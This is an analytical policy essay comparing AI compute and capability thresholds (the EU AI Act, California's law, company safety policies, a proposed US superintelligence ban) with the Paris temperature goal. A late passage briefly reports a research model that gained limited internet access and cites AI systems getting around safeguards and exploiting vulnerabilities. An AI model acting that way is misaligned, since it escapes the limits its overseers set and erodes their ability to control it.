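| Threshold | What it measures | Who measures it | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | The developer | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California's 2025 law | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | The developer | Incident reports, and a public safety plan for the largest companies | In force |
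| Company safety policies | Dangerous abilities | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Stronger safeguards, or a delay | Voluntary |
| International red lines | Risks that governments would agree never to accept | Undecided | Undecided | No agreement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence, or any of six "precursor" traits | A new federal department | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September 2026, not law |

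A model's training compute is the total number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train it. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the duties in the table then apply, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's abilities are too limited to pose such a risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains.

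Developers calculate the figure themselves by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one short stage of training described in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two AI models, 16 chips with a top speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of that speed, which comes to about 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU limit in about 17 days.

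Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order safety measures and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask the developer to withdraw the model. It prefers to start with technical talks, and most models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

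In 2023 President Biden set a US federal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for reporting to the government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California then used the same number in its law, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the state's expert advisers, had warned against relying on compute alone. It acknowledges that developers can estimate compute before they build a model and that data centre operators may be able to check it. But better algorithms quickly make any number out of date, and compute doesn't show how people will use the model.

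Company thresholds are supposed to track danger more directly. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement. A typical policy names an ability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards the company must have before it releases a model with that ability.

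In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Agreement by then now looks very unlikely. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but such a call isn't binding.

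The American bill goes furthest. It would ban any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar. Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that the bill would also ban systems with a single "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Other advanced AI development would stop until the new department had written safety rules.

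### How they compare with the Paris goal

People who work on AI thresholds often look to other industries for models. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a meeting with experts from nuclear power and aviation. The best-known comparison with climate policy is about science rather than targets. In 2023 the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an AI equivalent of the IPCC, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. According to UN Today, international rules for frontier AI probably cannot develop as slowly as they did in aviation, which had decades, because there are only "a few years at best". The comparison below with the temperature goal is an inference from the evidence on Paris and does not come from these sources.

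The Paris goal has two figures half a degree apart, while the proposed AI limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four would ban training above a specific compute limit, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The same author can also use different numbers for different purposes. One of the four, listed under the name Miotti, would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier plan by Miotti and Wasil that would reserve models above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium.

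Powers of ten have one of the qualities Schelling looked for in a focal point, because a negotiator can defend 10²⁵ more easily than 3 × 10²⁵. But governments could choose from several powers of ten, and each step up allows ten times as much computing. The EU's number already has a legal advantage over the others, so it may be the most natural one for governments to converge on.

Scientists in many countries measure the world's temperature independently, without the cooperation of coal companies. Training compute is a precise quantity, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's figures. No regulator has an independent technical way to check them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The figures also depend on the method of calculation. In *Thomson*, the total based on measured chip use was about 2.2 times the total based on a standard assumption of 30%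 use. A developer using that assumption could report a model as 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the better estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Abilities are even harder to measure. The first precursor trait in the American bill is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw existing systems. The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If "general intelligence" means matching human reasoning, a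 model that fits that description comes close to what the bill would ban.

Compute thresholds are much better than the Paris goal at assigning duties. A government can't work out its emissions target from "well below 2°C" without first settling its fair share, but a developer can tell before training begins whether a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. It must notify the EU within two weeks of knowing, according to the Act's text in DATUREX's *Recital 112*. The Paris goal assigned duties in a similar way only when governments and companies turned it into net-zero dates.

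The most important difference may be in the substitutes. A solar panel supplies electricity without the carbon dioxide, so a country that switches from coal to solar avoids the harm. Developers also have substitutes for training compute, but many of these only keep a model under the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model this way. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or have a model do more computing each time it answers a question. The result may be just as dangerous as a model above the threshold. None of the compute rules that *Beyond Training* lists imposes duties based on computing done after training.

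Cheap technology therefore helped the Paris goal but makes a compute threshold less effective. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only about an eighth as much in 2026 and would escape the EU presumption. Meanwhile, developers with bigger budgets would train many more models above the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and EU governments.

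Frontier AI has far fewer actors than climate policy. A handful of companies and two or three governments should find it easier to agree than nearly 200 countries, and each can see more of what the others do. But a small group can still face a prisoners' dilemma. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to global control of AI. If he is right about the stakes, each side has more to lose from holding back than a country has from paying extra for clean steel. The group may also grow. The California report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build influential models, and UN Today predicts openly available equivalents of the best models in less than a year.

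AI governance also has less time than climate policy had. Policies took about six years to catch up with what governments had pledged before Paris, and solar power needed decades of purchases before it could compete on price. The EU chose its compute threshold in 2023, began to enforce it in 2026 and gave older models until 2027. Four years is fast for a law, but several generations of models can appear in that time.

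A compute limit also shares a weakness with the Paris temperature goal, since nothing dangerous happens at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. Players in the laboratory games cooperated when they knew the point at which a real danger began, and regulators don't create such a danger by drawing a line for convenience. The limit can still work if crossing it brings penalties, which is how the EU law is meant to work.

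### Whether AI thresholds have changed conduct

Company policies provide the clearest cases. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened security against theft of the model. OpenAI took a similar step for biological risks in July 2025 with its ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. Both companies linked specific safeguards to a threshold they had already published, so the link between threshold and action is more direct than almost any in the evidence on the Paris goal.

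This doesn't show what the companies would have done without a threshold. A company worried about biological weapons might have added the same filters and written the threshold to match its plans, much as some governments put existing policies into their first NDCs. The threshold probably still affected when the filters were added, because it required companies to decide before release even though the evidence was uncertain.

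The companies can also change the rules. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered threats from employees with access to the systems that run the model. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe in advance, partly because competitors had made no such commitment.

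These changes resemble the banks' retreat from the net-zero alliances. In both cases companies accepted limits that were still distant, then loosened them when meeting them became expensive or competitors ignored them. Some revisions may have better reasons, since a policy from 2023 can contain requirements that turn out to be impractical. But a company that writes, measures and enforces its own threshold can easily mistake an inconvenient requirement for an impractical one.

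The evidence on the EU law so far is mostly about procedure. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and discussed their risk assessments with officials, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Several already had safety policies from the Seoul commitments. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the EU to verify what developers declare, including their compute.

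OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This was OpenAI's most drastic recent step, and it did not follow from a preset numerical threshold. The calls for tougher regulation that autumn also followed incidents. The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens with recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities.

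Energy policy often changed in response to incidents, as in Japan after Fukushima and in Europe after Russia cut gas deliveries. An incident gives everyone the same reason to act at the same time, without having to agree on where to set a threshold. But some of the harm has already happened by then, and attention fades. A threshold could help if it settles in advance what a company must do after an incident, such as how long it must stop and who decides when it can resume.

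### Testing the EU limit as researchers tested Paris

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to study than the Paris goal because some models fall above it and others below. Researchers can look for bunching, an unusually large number of models just under the threshold. Suppose they expect, based on earlier trends, ten models slightly below the threshold and ten slightly above. If they find 16 below and four above, about six developers probably changed their plans, or their compute calculations, because of the law. Repeating the test at 10²⁵ FLOP for models from before 2023 would show whether the pattern already existed.

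*Thomson* reports the kind of data this test needs. Its larger model took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a twentieth of the limit, so there is no sign that its developers were trying to stay under it. A cluster of models just below the limit would show that the law affected conduct, but not that it made anyone safer. Researchers would also need to test those models, in case their developers had found another way to reach the same abilities as models above the limit.

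Comparing outcomes with a forecast made beforehand is a weaker test of the law than it was of Paris. If many more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP than experts predicted in 2023, that wouldn't mean the law had failed, because it imposes duties on large models but doesn't forbid them. A fall in training compute would be just as hard to interpret. Developers might be avoiding the law, or they might have found that using more compute when running models gives better results for the money. The oil price crash makes studies of energy investment after Paris hard to interpret in the same way.

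Share prices would probably reveal little about how investors reacted to the EU's AI Act. When EU governments agreed on the law in December 2023, many AI developers were private, and others were small parts of huge companies such as Alphabet. Writing risk assessments costs so little relative to the value of such a company that an event study could miss the effect even if investors had fully priced it in.

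Studies of conduct look more promising. Researchers could compare safety testing, security and incident reports for models just above and just below the limit, or for models released shortly before and after August 2025, when the duties took effect for new models but not yet for older ones. As with the banks that joined the net-zero alliance, researchers would check whether the companies with duties changed more than the others. But a large developer may use the same procedures for all its models, in which case these comparisons would miss an effect that the law had on the whole company. There are also only tens of models to compare, and the companies that train the largest ones differ from the rest in many other ways.

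An expert survey could add the opinions of people inside the companies, but it would have the same hindsight problem as the OECD's survey on Paris. The end of the American reporting rule in 2025 is no better a test than the US exits from Paris, because the largest developers were still subject to other commitments and were preparing for the EU law.

The EU may soon create a better test of whether a threshold changes what developers do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that some experts have advised the EU to raise its limit to 10²⁶ FLOP. The duties would then no longer automatically apply to models between the old and new limits, while the rest of the law stayed the same. If the developers of those models cut back on risk assessments and security, the old limit had been affecting their behaviour. If they carried on as before, they would probably have taken the same precautions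 without it, although some might keep up procedures that they had adopted only because of the law.
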